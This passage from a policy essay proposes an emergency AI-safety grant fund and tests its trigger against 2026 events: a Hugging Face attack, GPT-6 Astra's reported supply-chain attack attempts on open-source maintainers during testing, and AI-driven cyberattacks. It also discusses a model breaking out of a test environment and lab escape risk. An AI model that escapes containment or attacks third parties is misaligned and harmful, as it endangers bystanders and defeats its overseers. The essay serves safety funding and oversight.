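Paying a grant in stages gives little protection if the first $4 million funds the dangerous work. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, but a model that broke out of OpenAI's test environment might also break out of a smaller organisation's laboratory. The fund should pay immediately for reading transcripts and interviewing staff. It should withhold money for reproducing the behaviour until a safety reviewer has inspected the laboratory.

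Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of causing an escape that does $500 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If a ten-day inspection halves that chance, it saves $5 million on average, so it is worthwhile unless delaying this part of the work costs more than $500,000 a day. Investigators could also reduce the risk by running the models inside the developer's own secure facilities.

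### Testing the trigger on recent events

The listed events would have forced at least four decisions between July and early December 2026.

**The Hugging Face attack.** The fund should have declared an emergency. LawAI, a research group that studies AI and the law, pointed out that the attack had actually harmed an uninvolved third party. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot", and perhaps the last. But there was little to fund in the first week. The fund could have offered about $1 million to pay the investigators and cover computing that did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill. An ordinary grant could have paid for training more investigators.

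**GPT-6 Astra.** The fund would have had some warning of this jump in capability. Before releasing the model, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI released Astra as its first model at that level.

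*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a large improvement over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Irregular's easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones, though neither model solved any in the hardest group. An emergency declaration was justified before the release. The fund could have spent perhaps $4 million on independent tests, if OpenAI allowed them, and on help for the people who maintain widely used free software.

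AISI's results of 1 December should not have led to another declaration. Astra and its successor solved the hardest simulation in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Astra was already in use. On the same day, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The fund could instead have asked whether its first grants had reached the right people.

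**AI-assisted cyberattacks** are the hardest case. On 3 November the NCSC's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in attacks, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September. An automatic declaration would therefore have come 8 to 12 weeks after the rise began, about as late as the World Bank's pandemic insurance. A named person could have acted sooner on reports from victims.

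It is less clear what the money should have paid for. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. More AI safety research would not have helped these victims.

A narrow declaration with a limit of about $3 million still seems right. Cybersecurity charities could have used the money to help small hospitals and other charities find forgotten keys and unprotected connections, which AI tools can now discover in minutes. They could also have taught these organisations to spot the tools, which the NCSC says are still easy to detect. A fund that had vetted only AI laboratories would have had nobody to pay for this work. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* says that fewer funders support this kind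 of defence than try to prevent the release of dangerous systems.

In early December, the White House AI task force met six large technology companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies were to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This was a real but very short policy window. The panel could have met within a week and given $1 million to organisations that already had draft standards for AI audits. It should have turned down anyone who still had to recruit a team.

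By these rough estimates, the fund would have spent about $9 million on quick grants in five months, and none of the four events required $40 million within days. That is a reason to start with a smaller fund, perhaps $50 million, unless donors mainly want protection against losing a large funder. In that case, even $120 million would replace only about six weeks of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants.

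### Objections

**A faster ordinary process would be enough.** Coefficient Giving's changes in 2026 support this view. It approved the mathematicians' institute in 12 days without declaring an emergency. Smaller funders can be even faster. The Falcon Fund, which Manifund runs, aims to decide within about a week on grants mostly between $25,000 and $150,000.

A 48-hour decision would be about ten days faster than the 12-day grant. In the earlier example, each day of delay to a $10 million project cost $350,000 on average, so saving ten days would be worth $3.5 million. It would probably have been worth much less after the Hugging Face attack, because the investigators were waiting for access. A funder that can make only one change should speed up its ordinary process, since that helps every grantee. The stronger reasons for a special process are that it provides cash no donor can withdraw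 and that the checks are agreed before anyone is in a hurry. A funder could add most of those checks to its ordinary process too.

**Having many independent funders reduces the risk of missing a good project but increases the risk of funding a dangerous one.** Suppose each of five independent funders has a 40% chance of rejecting a particular good project. All five would reject it only about 1% of the time. But if each also has a 20% chance of backing a particular dangerous project, at least one would back it about 67% of the time. Both effects would be weaker in practice because AI safety funders talk to one another and share donors.

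The emergency fund should supplement existing funders. When a safety reviewer blocks a project, the fund should tell the other funders why. They could still disagree, but they would know about the danger.

**Emergencies become permanent.** The test on recent events gives this objection considerable support. Four declarations of 90 days each would have kept some emergency rules in force for most of the second half of 2026, and AI companies will probably keep releasing more capable models. Limiting each declaration to one problem and one sum helps, because a declaration about cyberattacks does not allow a hurried grant for something else. The board should also be able to renew a declaration only once, because a problem that lasts more than 180 days needs a proper budget and ordinary reviews. A board could still declare the same emergency under a new name, but the outside reviewer could say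 so publicly.

**Secrecy prevents outside review.** An investigator's file may describe unfixed flaws or a company's trade secrets, which is a reason to withhold some details for a time but seldom a reason to hide the grant. METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI and still published 91 pages. The charity can publish the amount and the approvers' names on time, withhold technical details until the flaw is fixed, and let the outside reviewer read everything in confidence.

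A company may refuse to let the reviewer see its records. The fund can't force the company to agree, but it can make access a condition of the second payment and publicly report any refusal.

One objection is that private donors should not have this power. Nobody elected them, and several owe their fortunes to AI companies that the grants might embarrass or help. The objection is strongest for grants that influence policy, so those should require the panel's approval. Donors should not choose the two named people or sit on the panel. If a public body such as AISI can do the work, the fund should offer to help it before paying a private group to do it.

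The Future Society points out that no American federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. A private fund could pay for tests and investigations in the meantime, but it could not order a company to stop using a model. The fund might also make the lack of a federal plan seem less urgent to politicians. Whatever the fund's rules, donors would decide how large it is and whether to refill it. A government that objects to this control can pay for investigators and testers itself.
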